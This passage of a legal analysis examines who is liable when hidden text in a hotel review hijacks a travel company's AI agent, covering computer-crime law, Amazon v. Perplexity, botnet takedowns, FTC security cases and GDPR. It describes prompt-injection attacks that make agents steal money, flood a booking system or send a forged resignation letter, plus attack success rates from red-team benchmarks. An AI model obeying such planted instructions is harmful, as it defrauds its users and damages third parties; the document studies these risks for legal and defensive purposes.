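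*R v Caffrey* illustrates the burden of proof. Neil Barrett, an expert witness for the prosecution, complained afterwards that it is difficult to prove that something has not happened. The verdict does not establish that a Trojan can vanish, or even that there was one, because a jury gives no reasons and its verdict binds no later court. The two sides disputed who had launched the attack. If it was a stranger, Caffrey had committed no crime, however badly he had looked after his computer.

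Someone accused of an attack by an agent could raise the same defense, sometimes with better evidence. The program that runs an agent can record every page the model read and every tool it called, so the hidden text may survive in a log after the attacker has deleted the page. But the log only helps if the deployer kept it, and a person who wanted to attack the hotel could plant the text, send an agent to read it and then pose as a victim. The defense is also weaker in a civil suit, because the hotel would only have to show that its version was more likely than not. The doubt that was enough to acquit Caffrey might not be enough for a defendant to win a civil case.

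### What the government does to owners' machines

Coreflood was a botnet of hundreds of thousands of Windows computers that stole financial information. In April 2011, the Department of Justice filed a civil complaint, carried out criminal seizure warrants and obtained a temporary restraining order. The government then replaced the criminals' server with its own. Infected computers regularly contacted the server for commands, and Dark Reading's *FBI Busts Coreflood Botnet* explains that the substitute replied with one that disabled the malware.

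The court's authority came from laws that let federal judges stop illegal wiretapping and certain continuing frauds. The Department of Justice relied on the same laws in 2014 against the Gameover Zeus botnet. The orders targeted the criminals. In the Coreflood case, according to the Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*, the later injunction prohibited the operators from using the botnet for fraud and authorized the FBI and the US Marshals to run the substitute server.

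Officials in the Coreflood takedown were cautious with the owners of infected computers. They promised not to look at anything stored on the machines, and owners who wanted to keep Coreflood could opt out. Disabling the malware did not remove it, and eWeek reported that the FBI obtained each victim's written consent before sending an uninstall command. eWeek also reported that the botnet shrank by 95%. An FBI agent told the court that reaching every owner and getting consent would be very difficult.

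A search warrant does not need the owner's consent. Until December 2016, however, a federal judge could usually authorize a search only within the judge's own district, and a botnet has machines in most districts. An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now lets a judge authorize remote access to computers outside the district if someone has used technology to conceal the computers' location. In a hacking investigation, the judge can also do so if the machines are "protected computers that have been damaged without authorization" and are in five or more districts. Under that second provision, the owner is by definition someone whose property an offender has damaged. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant.

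Later operations changed settings on the owners' equipment. In 2024 the Department of Justice got court approval to change the firewall rules on privately owned routers to disconnect them from Moobot, a botnet under Russian control. Owners could undo the changes with a factory reset, but the department warned that this would also restore the factory password and leave the router open to the same attack unless they changed it. So the department knew that some owners had been careless with passwords, and it responded by giving them advice.

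Operation Masquerade followed in April 2026. A Russian military intelligence unit had used known vulnerabilities to take over TP-Link routers in homes and small offices and redirected some of their traffic to steal passwords and emails. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*, the FBI sent the American routers commands that collected evidence about the intruders, restored the proper settings and closed off the original way in. The FBI had tested the commands on the affected models and did not collect the content of users' communications. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* points out that the owners did not know about the operation beforehand. The FBI worked with internet providers to notify them.

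Other operations in 2026 targeted the criminals' infrastructure without touching the owners' devices. In March, American, Canadian and German authorities dismantled the systems behind four botnets that had compromised more than three million devices, according to Krebs on Security (2026). In September, an international operation disrupted Sality, which had been infecting machines since 2003. The Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes the bots as "victim computers" whose owners typically didn't know they were infected.

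The Gootloader operation of November 2026 is the closest match to the review website in the travel example, because many of the hijacked machines were web servers that infected other people's computers. Criminals used the malware in ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, who lost about $28.8 million. With court authorization, the government removed it from more than 100 servers, including compromised WordPress sites. The Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) presents this as a rescue of the servers.

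The government did not announce a charge, a fine or even a bill for an owner in any of these operations. This is good evidence of how prosecutors see owners, but it would not decide a lawsuit. No ransomware victim asked those courts for damages from the owner of a WordPress site, and an owner described as a victim in a press release may still have been careless. The operations could even hurt an owner in a later case, because someone who ignored a notice from an internet provider would find it hard to plead ignorance.

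An owner who is treated as a victim is also not entitled to keep running the machine as before. In *Zombie Botnets*, Maurushat (2010) prefers that internet providers confine an infected computer to a few safe services until somebody has cleaned it, and compares this to towing a car that is dangerous without the driver's knowledge. Cleaning can be expensive, since removal tools may fail or destroy data, and the only sure method is to erase the disk and start again.

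The Coreflood method might work on injected agents that keep checking a server for orders, as Rehberger's did. The FBI could seize the server and post an instruction in plain English telling each agent to delete the planted task. But Rehberger's agents didn't always follow their orders, so some agents would probably continue the task. The injection in the travel example has no server to seize, so someone would have to remove the review, and the travel company would have to stop its own agent.

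### Is hidden text a crime?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US statute against hacking, contains several offenses that might apply to whoever wrote the hotel review. One covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds authorized access, and thereby obtains information. Another covers anyone who knowingly gains such access with intent to defraud and obtains something of value. A third, in subsection (a)(5)(A), covers anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. This third offense does not mention access, and nearly every computer on the internet counts as a protected computer.

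Neither the travel company nor its customer commits any of these offenses by running an agent that a stranger has taken over, because neither intends the theft or the flood. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a student article by Khanna in the *Cornell Policy Review*, argues that the statute also fails to reach the stranger. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court treated authorization as a matter of gates that are either up or down. Khanna argues that the attacker passes through no gate by writing on a page, while the agent, which has valid credentials, passes through every gate legitimately and cannot supply the criminal intent. Khanna also doubts that ordinary language counts as a program, information, code or command under the transmission offense. Even if it does, the agent's own decisions come between the posting of the text and the damage.

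A hidden paragraph is surely "information", which the statute lists alongside "command", even if a judge might hesitate to call an English sentence a command. The attacker doesn't have to send the text to the agent personally, since causing the transmission is enough, and a person who addresses hidden text to AI agents wants them to fetch it. Khanna also cites the law professor Orin Kerr, who regards SQL injection as unauthorized and illegal although the attacker types into a box open to everyone. An attacker can therefore break the law by entering malicious text even where anyone is allowed to enter text.

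The damage requirement is a more serious limit, because the CFAA defines damage as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Knocking out the hotel's booking system clearly qualifies, although a prosecutor would still have to prove that the thief meant to do it and wasn't just careless about how often the agent would check for rooms. Taking $4,000 from the customer's card doesn't cause this kind of impairment. To charge the thief for taking the money, a prosecutor would need either the computer fraud offense, which requires access, or an ordinary fraud statute with no access requirement, such as the wire fraud statute.

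The idea of an innocent instrument helps with the access offenses. If a poisoner gives a nurse a syringe, says it contains medicine, and the nurse's injection kills the patient, the poisoner is the murderer and the nurse has committed no crime. Section 2(b) of Title 18 applies this idea to federal crimes generally. It punishes anyone who willfully causes an act that would be a federal crime if they had performed it directly. The thief could not lawfully have logged in to the customer's payment account, and on this reasoning it should make no difference that an agent with a valid login did so on the thief's instructions. The agent's lack of intent then doesn't matter, because the relevant intent is the thief's.

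Unlike the nurse, an agent is not a person, but this seems to strengthen the case for holding the injector responsible, because criminals have always been responsible for what they do with tools. But this tool belonged to someone else and was partly following that person's instructions, and courts have said almost nothing about such cases. Khanna's argument therefore shows that the statute is uncertain in marginal cases, not that it has a gap that would let most malicious injectors go free.

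Khanna's proposed amendment could make matters worse. It would extend "exceeds authorized access" to cases where something compels an authorized system to act outside its user's purposes. Those words describe what happens to the agent without identifying the offender, so a carelessly drafted version might cover the person whose agent was hijacked. Congress would do better to specify that the offender is the person who wrote or planted the instructions.

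### Amazon v. Perplexity

The appeals court's decision concerned an agent that was doing what its user wanted. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon.com inside the user's password-protected account. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this. Perplexity declined to have the browser identify itself when the Assistant was active, a step that would have let Amazon block it. After technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed, Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and its California equivalent.

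On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that holds until a full trial. She thought the question was close, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but found that Amazon would probably win. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, she reasoned that Amazon had not authorized Perplexity, and that a customer's permission to enter the customer's own account could not make up for that. The order never took full effect, because the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, suspended it on March 17 during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

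The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on August 4. Its opinion, by Judge Milan Smith, focuses on the word "access", which *Van Buren* had defined as entering a computer system or part of one. When a customer asks the Assistant to find something, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the customer's computer communicates with Amazon, so Perplexity's servers did not enter Amazon's directly.

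Perplexity did not access Amazon through the Assistant either. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the judges regarded the Assistant as a tool, however advanced. The customer accessed Amazon with the tool's help. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) describes two further reasons. Courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor, even in a civil case, and Amazon's interpretation might have made ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity get in. The California claim also failed, because although that state's law defines access more broadly, it too applies to the person who gains access or causes it.

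In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit had instead held a company liable for continuing to operate on Facebook after being told to stop, even though users had given permission. The judges distinguished that case because most of the opinion was about authorization and assumed that access had occurred. They also had before them *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a browser extension had only collected data that Meta had already sent to its users. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the Assistant was more active than the extension, but that in both cases the software company's servers had no direct contact with the website's.

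Amazon also failed to show that it would suffer harm that money could not repair. Its evidence of security risks was limited, and the court considered the harm from a worse shopping experience too abstract. The court thought that customers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame the Assistant.

The opinion is narrow. The panel wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law, which covers negligence (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Eric Goldman, whose blog published the article, added comments quoting a footnote that preserves Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley adds that an agent with more autonomy, or one that contacts a website from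 its maker's own servers, might be treated differently. The panel was also only predicting who would win, based on the evidence so far.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on August 18 to rehear the case. According to MLex's summary of the petition (2026), Amazon argued that the decision left website owners exposed to the "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of agents that those owners were best placed to guard against. The court denied the request on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling stands, and the case is back in the district court.

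### When the user never meant it

Even if the user is the one who accesses a website, it doesn't follow that the customer in the travel example attacked the hotel. The customer intended the agent to visit travel sites, perhaps including the hotel's, but did not intend to disable anything. The CFAA has a lesser offense that requires no intent to cause damage, but it applies only to someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorization. Visiting a public booking page probably doesn't qualify, since the Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that collecting public data from a website is not access without authorization. The risk is greater for a user who knowingly sends an agent into a password-protected system after the system's owner has specifically told them not to. If a stranger's hidden text then makes the agent do damage there, not having intended the damage might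 not be a complete defense for the user.

The decision is less helpful in determining who else might be accessing the hotel's system. In the Perplexity case, the requests came from the customer's computer and the Assistant was acting at the customer's direction, so the judges didn't have to decide which fact mattered more. After an injection, the requests still come from the user's computer, but the agent is following the attacker's instructions. A court that looked to the computer would find that the user of a browser like Comet had accessed the site without wanting to, while a court that looked to the instructions would find that the attacker had accessed it. The second reading fits better with a statute about intentional intrusion.

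But the attacker's lawyer could also quote the opinion, because the court held that Perplexity's sending directions to the Assistant was not by itself access to Amazon's computers. Someone who writes a hidden passage does no more than send directions. A prosecutor could reply that Perplexity's directions served the customer's request, whereas the attacker's subverted it. Charging the transmission offense or using section 2(b) would be safer still, since neither requires proof that the attacker personally entered the hotel's system.

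The ruling is unlikely to give the travel company much protection. Its agent probably runs on the company's own servers and contacts the hotel's booking system from there, an arrangement Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid, so the company may well have "accessed" the hotel's computers. Its lack of intent to harm them protects it under the CFAA but is no defense to negligence. If the company argues that the Ninth Circuit has made users responsible for what their agents do, the hotel can point out that the judges declined to address tort claims.

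### Suing the attacker

The CFAA also allows victims to sue. The hotel must show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include revenue lost because of an interruption of service. It can therefore seek the $90,000 in missed bookings from the thief, although the economic loss rule might prevent it from recovering that money in a negligence suit against the travel company. The hotel cannot sue the vendor under the CFAA for a badly designed model, because the statute rules out civil claims for negligent design of software.

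Businesses have sued people who hijack computers. One federal case in New York concerned a botnet of more than ten million devices. The claim relied on the transmission and fraud offenses, because the operators had sent malware and commands to the devices without their users' knowledge. Prompt injection has also led to litigation. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts, alleging that Pathway had typed prompts designed to make the system disclose its confidential instructions.

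The OpenEvidence complaint is a limited guide for the hotel because it named a rival company that had allegedly typed the prompts itself, and it concerned trade secrets, not damage to an outsider. The hotel would have to start with an anonymous review and a bank account that the thief has probably emptied. Tracing the thief from there would probably be hard. Maurushat writes that botnet operators register services under false names, pay with stolen cards and are often almost impossible to trace. A suit against an unknown attacker can still be worth bringing if a judge will order a web host or domain registry to cut off the attacker's infrastructure, but it is unlikely to recover the $90,000.

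## What have regulators and courts demanded of those who run unpatched systems?

Organizations that leave their systems open to attack can face penalties and lawsuits even though a criminal did the damage. The law treats them much more harshly than the owners of botnet computers. But most of the cases protect people who gave the organization their data or money, and most involve a flaw that it could have fixed cheaply. In the travel example, the customer closely resembles the people these rules protect, but the hotel does not. Prompt injection also differs from most of the flaws in these cases because nobody has a cheap fix for it.

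### The FTC's unfairness test

In the United States, much of the pressure on companies to secure their systems comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. It relies mainly on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A deception case requires a misleading claim, such as a false promise of encryption, but the FTC can bring an unfairness case against a company that promised nothing.

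In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), Judge Ambro of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighboring states, traced the history of the FTC's unfairness rule. In 1964, while dealing with cigarette advertising, the FTC announced that it would consider whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral or unscrupulous, and whether it caused substantial injury. In the 1970s it used its power over unfair practices in a controversial campaign against advertising to children, and Congress asked it to be clearer. In 1980 the FTC responded by dropping immorality as a separate ground and concentrating on injury. Congress wrote the new test into the statute in 1994.

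The FTC can call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC could probably show the first two conditions for the travel company's agent. The customer lost $4,000 because of a passage that human visitors could not see. The FTC does not have to wait for a loss, and Zscaler's experiment with the fake license fee is the kind of evidence that could show an injury is likely. The third condition would be more contentious, because customers like an agent that can finish a booking without interrupting them. The FTC would have to show that this convenience does not outweigh the thefts that come with it.

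Only the FTC can enforce section 5. Neither the customer nor the hotel could use it to sue the travel company.

### Known flaws and cheap fixes

One of the FTC's first data security cases involved SQL injection, an older attack similar to prompt injection. Guess, a clothing company, kept its online customers' card numbers in a database connected to its website. From at least October 2000, visitors could make the site display any table in the database by typing certain characters into the browser's address bar. In February 2002, a visitor did this and read the card numbers. The FTC alleged in its complaint, *In the Matter of Guess?, Inc* (2003), that experts had been warning about such attacks since at least 1997 and that a security organization had offered free protection against them since 1998.

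Both FTC charges against Guess were for deception. The company had told customers that it stored their information in encrypted form "at all times" and that it had security measures in place. The FTC therefore never applied the unfairness test, although the second charge required it to explain what measures would have been reasonable. Guess settled without admitting a violation. According to the FTC, Guess had to set up a security program and have an independent professional certify it within a year and every other year after that. Each violation of the final order could cost the company up to $11,000.

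The FTC later made similar accusations against other retailers. In its announcement, it alleged that the pet supplies company Petco had failed to use "simple, readily available defenses" against SQL injection. eWeek's *FTC Wags Finger at Retail Site for Weak Data Security* describes the defenses that the clothing company Life Is Good had neglected as "simple, free or low-cost". Life Is Good had to pay for an outside audit every other year for 20 years.

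In 2005 the FTC began bringing unfairness cases over weak security. Nearly every company settled, so the courts had little opportunity to decide whether the agency had this power. Wyndham, a hotel company, contested its case. Hackers had broken into its network once in 2008 and twice in 2009, taking the card details of more than 619,000 people and causing at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. According to the FTC, Wyndham let its hotels store card numbers in readable text and had no firewall at critical points in its network. One hotel used "micros" as both the user name and the password for a system made by Micros. Another ran an operating system that had gone more than three years without a security update. Wyndham did not check its network for the malware used in the first attack, and the hackers used it again.

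Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals have victimized the business itself. The court could think of no authority for this and held that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if its own conduct was not the most direct cause. It added that Wyndham could hardly call the second and third attacks unforeseeable. Wyndham also warned that the FTC would soon sue supermarkets for leaving banana peels on the floor, and the court replied that a supermarket where 619,000 customers had slipped should not expect immunity.

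Wyndham's other main argument was that nobody had told it which security measures the law required. The court held that the statute gave enough notice because it calls for weighing the probability and size of the harm that consumers face at a given level of security against what stronger security would cost them. A company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find against it. Wyndham had been hacked three times, and the FTC had published a security guide in 2007 and several complaints against other companies for similar failures. The court did not decide whether Wyndham had broken the law, because the appeal came before trial, when judges assume that the allegations are true.

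The case against Equifax, a credit reporting company, involved a patch that Equifax knew about and meant to install. In March 2017 US-CERT, a federal cybersecurity team, alerted companies to a critical flaw in some open-source software. Equifax's security team ordered staff to patch every vulnerable system within 48 hours. Nobody checked that they had, and the database that handled consumers' inquiries about their credit files remained unpatched until the security team noticed suspicious traffic in July. By then hackers had used the flaw to get into the network and found a file of administrators' passwords in plain text. The breach affected about 147 million people.

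In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and up to $700 million, to settle with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and 50 states and territories. The guaranteed amount included $300 million for a consumer compensation fund, $175 million for the states and territories, and $100 million in civil penalties for the bureau. Equifax would add up to $125 million to the fund if the initial $300 million ran out (FTC, 2019). The total is a poor guide to what the FTC could get from the travel company by itself, because nearly half of the guaranteed amount went to the bureau, states and territories, and the FTC also accused Equifax of breaking a data security rule that applies only to financial institutions.

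The FTC turned this approach into a general warning on January 4, 2022. A few weeks earlier, researchers had disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many companies use to record what their software does. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text, so here too software treated data as a command. Bracewell's *FTC Warns Use of "Full Legal Authority"* quotes the FTC as telling organizations they have "a duty to take reasonable steps to mitigate known software vulnerabilities". According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Warns Companies to Remediate the Log4j Vulnerability*, the agency promised to pursue companies that failed to protect consumer data from Log4j "or similar known vulnerabilities in the future". A warning does not create a legal duty, but after this one, a company that ignored a published patch would find it very difficult to argue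 that it had no notice.

The FTC has continued to bring these cases under the Trump administration. In 2025 it alleged that GoDaddy, a web-hosting company with about five million customers, had left patching to its product teams and had no central way to check whether they did it. In the fall of 2019, GoDaddy had 30,000 servers running operating systems so old that their makers no longer issued patches, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of GoDaddy Inc*. The FTC finalized a settlement in May 2025 (Parker Poe, 2025). An outside vendor told Illuminate, an education technology company, about numerous weaknesses as early as 2020, and Illuminate did not fix them, according to the complaint described in Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders*. The FTC gave final approval to its order against Illuminate on June 5, 2026, according to the National Law Review's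 *When “We Take Security Seriously” Isn’t Enough* (2026).

### What these cases mean for an attack without a patch

In an article on hacking law, Khanna relies on the Guess settlement to argue that developers may owe their users a duty to guard against prompt injection. Prompt injection and SQL injection are alike, but the settlement is weak support for a duty. Guess admitted nothing, the FTC had accused it of making false promises and not of negligence, and a settlement does not bind any court. More importantly, the FTC built its SQL injection cases on the fact that simple defenses were already available, and no comparable defense exists for the travel company's agent.

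The company could still face a deception case from the FTC if it advertised that hidden instructions could not affect its agent. The advertisement would be false whether or not anyone knew how to prevent the attack. The lack of a fix would make the case easier, because the company would have no reasonable basis for promising complete protection against an unsolved problem.

Many of the FTC's complaints also address what happened after hackers got in. Equifax had not separated its database servers, so a hacker who got into one could move on to others. Wyndham had put few limits on what outside suppliers could reach. The closest example is Illusory Systems, which did business as Nomad and ran a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. In June 2022 it released inadequately tested code, and on August 1 hackers began using a flaw in that code to take about $186 million of customers'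 assets, nearly everything the service held. The FTC alleged that poor security and incident response had kept Nomad from reacting in time, and that Nomad had failed to use widely known technologies that might have reduced customers' losses.

The Nomad case extends the FTC's data security work to stolen money, which is what the travel company's customer lost. It also shows that the FTC will blame a company for having no means of stopping a theft in progress. A similar complaint against the travel company could focus on the agent's ability to send $4,000 to a stranger with nothing in place to check the transfer, rather than on the injection. Wyndham's experience suggests that the first such theft would be the easiest to excuse. A company that kept running the same agent unchanged after a second theft would struggle to argue that it lacked fair notice.

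The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over prompt injection, and it seems unlikely to start with a new theory of unfairness. Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* reports that the agency's leaders have moved away from novel uses of section 5, although it remains active in data security. Holland & Knight (2026) describes AI enforcement as mostly about false claims, in keeping with a White House plan to limit legal theories that could hold back AI. For now, a deployer probably faces more risk from the FTC over its advertising than over the design of its agent.

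### Employees who sued over stolen data

Victims who want compensation usually have to bring their own claims. The economic loss rule is as much a problem for them as for the hotel, since stolen data seldom injures anyone physically. In the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), however, a medical center's employees overcame both that rule and the argument that a criminal was to blame.

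The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) required its employees to provide their Social Security numbers, tax forms and bank details. Thieves stole the records of all 62,000 current and former employees and used some of the records to file fraudulent tax returns. The employees sued for negligence, alleging that UPMC had stored the records on an internet-connected system without proper encryption, firewalls or login checks.

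The trial court dismissed the negligence claim because the losses were purely financial. It also worried that a duty to protect data would produce hundreds of thousands of lawsuits and put some organizations out of business, and it noted that there was no generally accepted standard of care. An intermediate appeals court agreed, seeing no reason to make employers pay for better security when nothing could prevent every breach. One judge dissented, arguing that a duty of care can be worthwhile even if it does not prevent all harm. A deployer could use the majority's argument for prompt injection almost word for word.

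The state's supreme court reversed the decision. It reasoned that UPMC had itself created the risk of a breach by collecting the data and storing it on an insecure system, so the ordinary duty of reasonable care applied and the court did not need to create a new one. The justices rejected UPMC's portrayal of itself as a bystander that merely possessed records when a criminal targeted them.

The theft was not a superseding cause either. The court followed a Pennsylvania case, *Ford v. Jeffries*, about a neglected building that caught fire and damaged the house next door. Under that case, an owner who should have realized that the property's condition was likely to give someone an opportunity to commit a crime remains responsible when the crime happens. UPMC's security, as the employees described it, gave a hacker the same sort of opportunity.

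The court held that the economic loss rule depends on the source of the duty the defendant broke. A claimant must sue under the contract if the duty exists only because of that contract, but can recover in negligence, even for purely financial loss, if the duty exists independently of any contract. The employees' claim rested on an independent duty, and the court sent it back for further proceedings without deciding whether UPMC had been careless.

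Ropes & Gray (2019) called this the first decision in which a state supreme court formally recognized a duty to safeguard such data. UPMC told the justices that most jurisdictions to consider the question had dismissed data breach claims under the economic loss rule, and an Illinois appeals court had declined in 2010 to recognize a duty to protect the personal information of former Chicago school employees. People whose data was stolen can therefore still lose, depending on the state, but they have had some success, while no court has made a bot owner pay a stranger.

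### Why it is harder for a stranger

One reason for the difference is that an organization knows whose data it holds. UPMC had 62,000 employees on its list and could have worked out before the breach roughly how many people might sue, while the owner of a hijacked computer cannot tell whom it will attack. UPMC had also required its employees to provide the records, which left them no way to protect themselves. Those records were what a thief would want, whereas the targets of a botnet have given nothing to the owners of the hijacked computers.

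The customer in the travel example is in a similar position to the employees in *Dittman*. The travel company accepted control of the customer's card and connected it to software that reads text written by strangers, which looks like the affirmative conduct that created a risk in that case. But the customer has a contract with the company, and the company's lawyers would argue that any duty to protect the card comes from that contract.

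Any duty the travel company owes the hotel must arise outside a contract. Taken literally, *Dittman* would therefore prevent the economic loss rule from barring the hotel's claim, at least in Pennsylvania. The hotel could also argue that the company created the risk by running the agent, just as UPMC did by storing the records.

A footnote in the opinion makes this less certain. In *Aikens v. Baltimore and Ohio Railroad* (1985), a derailed train damaged a factory, and workers who lost wages when production fell could not recover those wages from the railroad. That court feared claims from everyone in the economic chain, and reasoned that a careless railroad has no reason to foresee harm to contracts it doesn't know about. The supreme court did not overrule *Aikens*, but explained it as a case about people whose losses arose from a relationship with someone else that the defendant didn't know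 about.

The travel company would compare the hotel's lost bookings to the workers' lost wages, since both depend on dealings with third parties. But the workers lost wages because of what happened to their employer, whereas the agent sent its requests directly to the hotel's own system. A company that sells travel also knows that hotels have bookings to lose. The hotel has the stronger argument, though *Dittman* does not settle the question and courts outside Pennsylvania need not follow it.

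The hotel has already lost money, which gives it an advantage in federal court over many people whose data has been stolen. Federal courts will hear a claim only from someone with standing, which requires a concrete injury, and a person whose stolen data nobody has misused may not have one. Some of the *Dittman* employees alleged only a greater risk of identity theft.

The FTC's cases recognize outsiders slightly more. Section 5 protects "consumers", a broader word than customers, and the complaint against GoDaddy mentioned the danger to people who visited its customers' websites. Those customers were typically small businesses, so the FTC's protection would not necessarily exclude the hotel for being a business. Still, the case centered on the harm GoDaddy's customers had suffered, and the complaint described visitors as people at risk of further harm.

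### Security duties under European data protection law

European law states the duty to secure personal data more directly. Under Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organizations must take technical and organizational measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. This resembles the cost-benefit comparison in *Wyndham*, but it is a positive duty, so a regulator does not have to show that anyone suffered substantial injury. Britain kept a very similar regulation after leaving the European Union.

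The duty falls on the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and on any processor that handles the data for it. Article 33 normally requires the controller to notify the regulator of a breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Suppose the hidden passage in the hotel review had made the agent email the customer's passport details to the thief. The travel company would probably be the controller, because it decided to offer the agent and chose what the agent could see, so it would have to report the leak even though a stranger had caused it.

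The blog secureagentics reaches the same conclusion about a support agent that sends a customer's medical history to a stranger because of a prompt injection. In its view, the deployer has to report the breach and "mostly" can't pass the blame to the company that supplied the model. This is a sensible reading of the reporting rule, but it goes too far if it means that model suppliers have no duties under the GDPR, because a supplier that acts as a processor has its own obligation under Article 32. A company with appropriate security can still suffer a breach, so having to report one doesn't mean that it broke the law.

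The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, published a report on AI agents in January 2026. According to secureagentics, the regulator expects organizations to "demonstrate dynamic oversight" of their agents, but accepts that making the end user responsible for governance will not always work. It suggested that suppliers might eventually have to build strong controls into agents before anyone deploys them.

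None of this would help the hotel recover its lost bookings. The GDPR protects information about living people, and the agent's flood of requests stopped the hotel's business without exposing anyone's data.

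## What is reasonable care against an attack that no patch stops?

Equifax was easy to accuse of carelessness because a patch existed and the company had not installed it. No patch exists for prompt injection, so the travel company's lawyers will say that it did everything it could. The hotel's lawyers will reply that a company that knew strangers could hijack its agent should not have let the agent spend money and send requests unchecked. To decide, a court would need to know what the available defenses achieve and cost, and how negligence law treats a danger that care can reduce but not remove.

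### What makers and security agencies concede

The companies that sell agents do not claim to have eliminated prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company built an automated attacker to find attacks on the agent in its web browser. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI trained the agent to resist the new attacks, but conceded that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

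David C had reached much the same conclusion for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre two weeks earlier, and pointed to SQL injection as a warning. That attack is preventable, but it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults made it rare. David C tells organizations to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, meaning a risk that remains after every precaution, and to be wary of any product whose seller claims to stop it. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

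The travel company could put these statements in evidence to support its claim that nobody could have sold it complete protection, but the other side could cite them as further published warnings that the company had.

One result from 2026 seems to contradict them. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on a browser agent running Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. But if each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero successes in 129 is compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3%. Attackers also adapt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Fable 5.1, says that its browser tests reused attacks first developed against an older model, so someone who studied the current model might do better.

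### How much training helps

Developers make a model more resistant by finding injections that work on it and training it to ignore them. The usual measure of the result is the attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

The most useful public comparison comes from Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through open competitions. Its benchmark has 37 scenarios in which hidden text is meant to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking data or sending money. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and that an attacker with fifteen attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once. For most other companies' models, the chance with fifteen attempts was between 24% and 53%.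 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, gives 8.5% on almost the same set of attacks, down from 27.0% for the company's previous model.

So the travel company's choice of model could change a thief's chances more than twentyfold. The choice is therefore itself a precaution, and the hotel's lawyers can check it against published figures.

A deployer that looks at only one of these scores could choose badly, though. The Decoder gives Opus 5 a fifteen-attempt rate of 2.0%, while Anthropic's later report, which covers more scenarios and attacks, gives 4.8%. Gray Swan's attacks are also fixed in advance. For a harder test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Anthropic models, and then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. The attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1,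 Anthropic's best performer on the public benchmark, but in only seven against Sonnet 5.

Anthropic points out that the coding test favors the attacker, who practices on the test scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know how a target has set up its agent, and repeated failures may expose them. But a thief who hides instructions in a hotel review doesn't have to attack the same agent repeatedly. If 5,000 agents read the review and each has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying the instructions, about five will obey.

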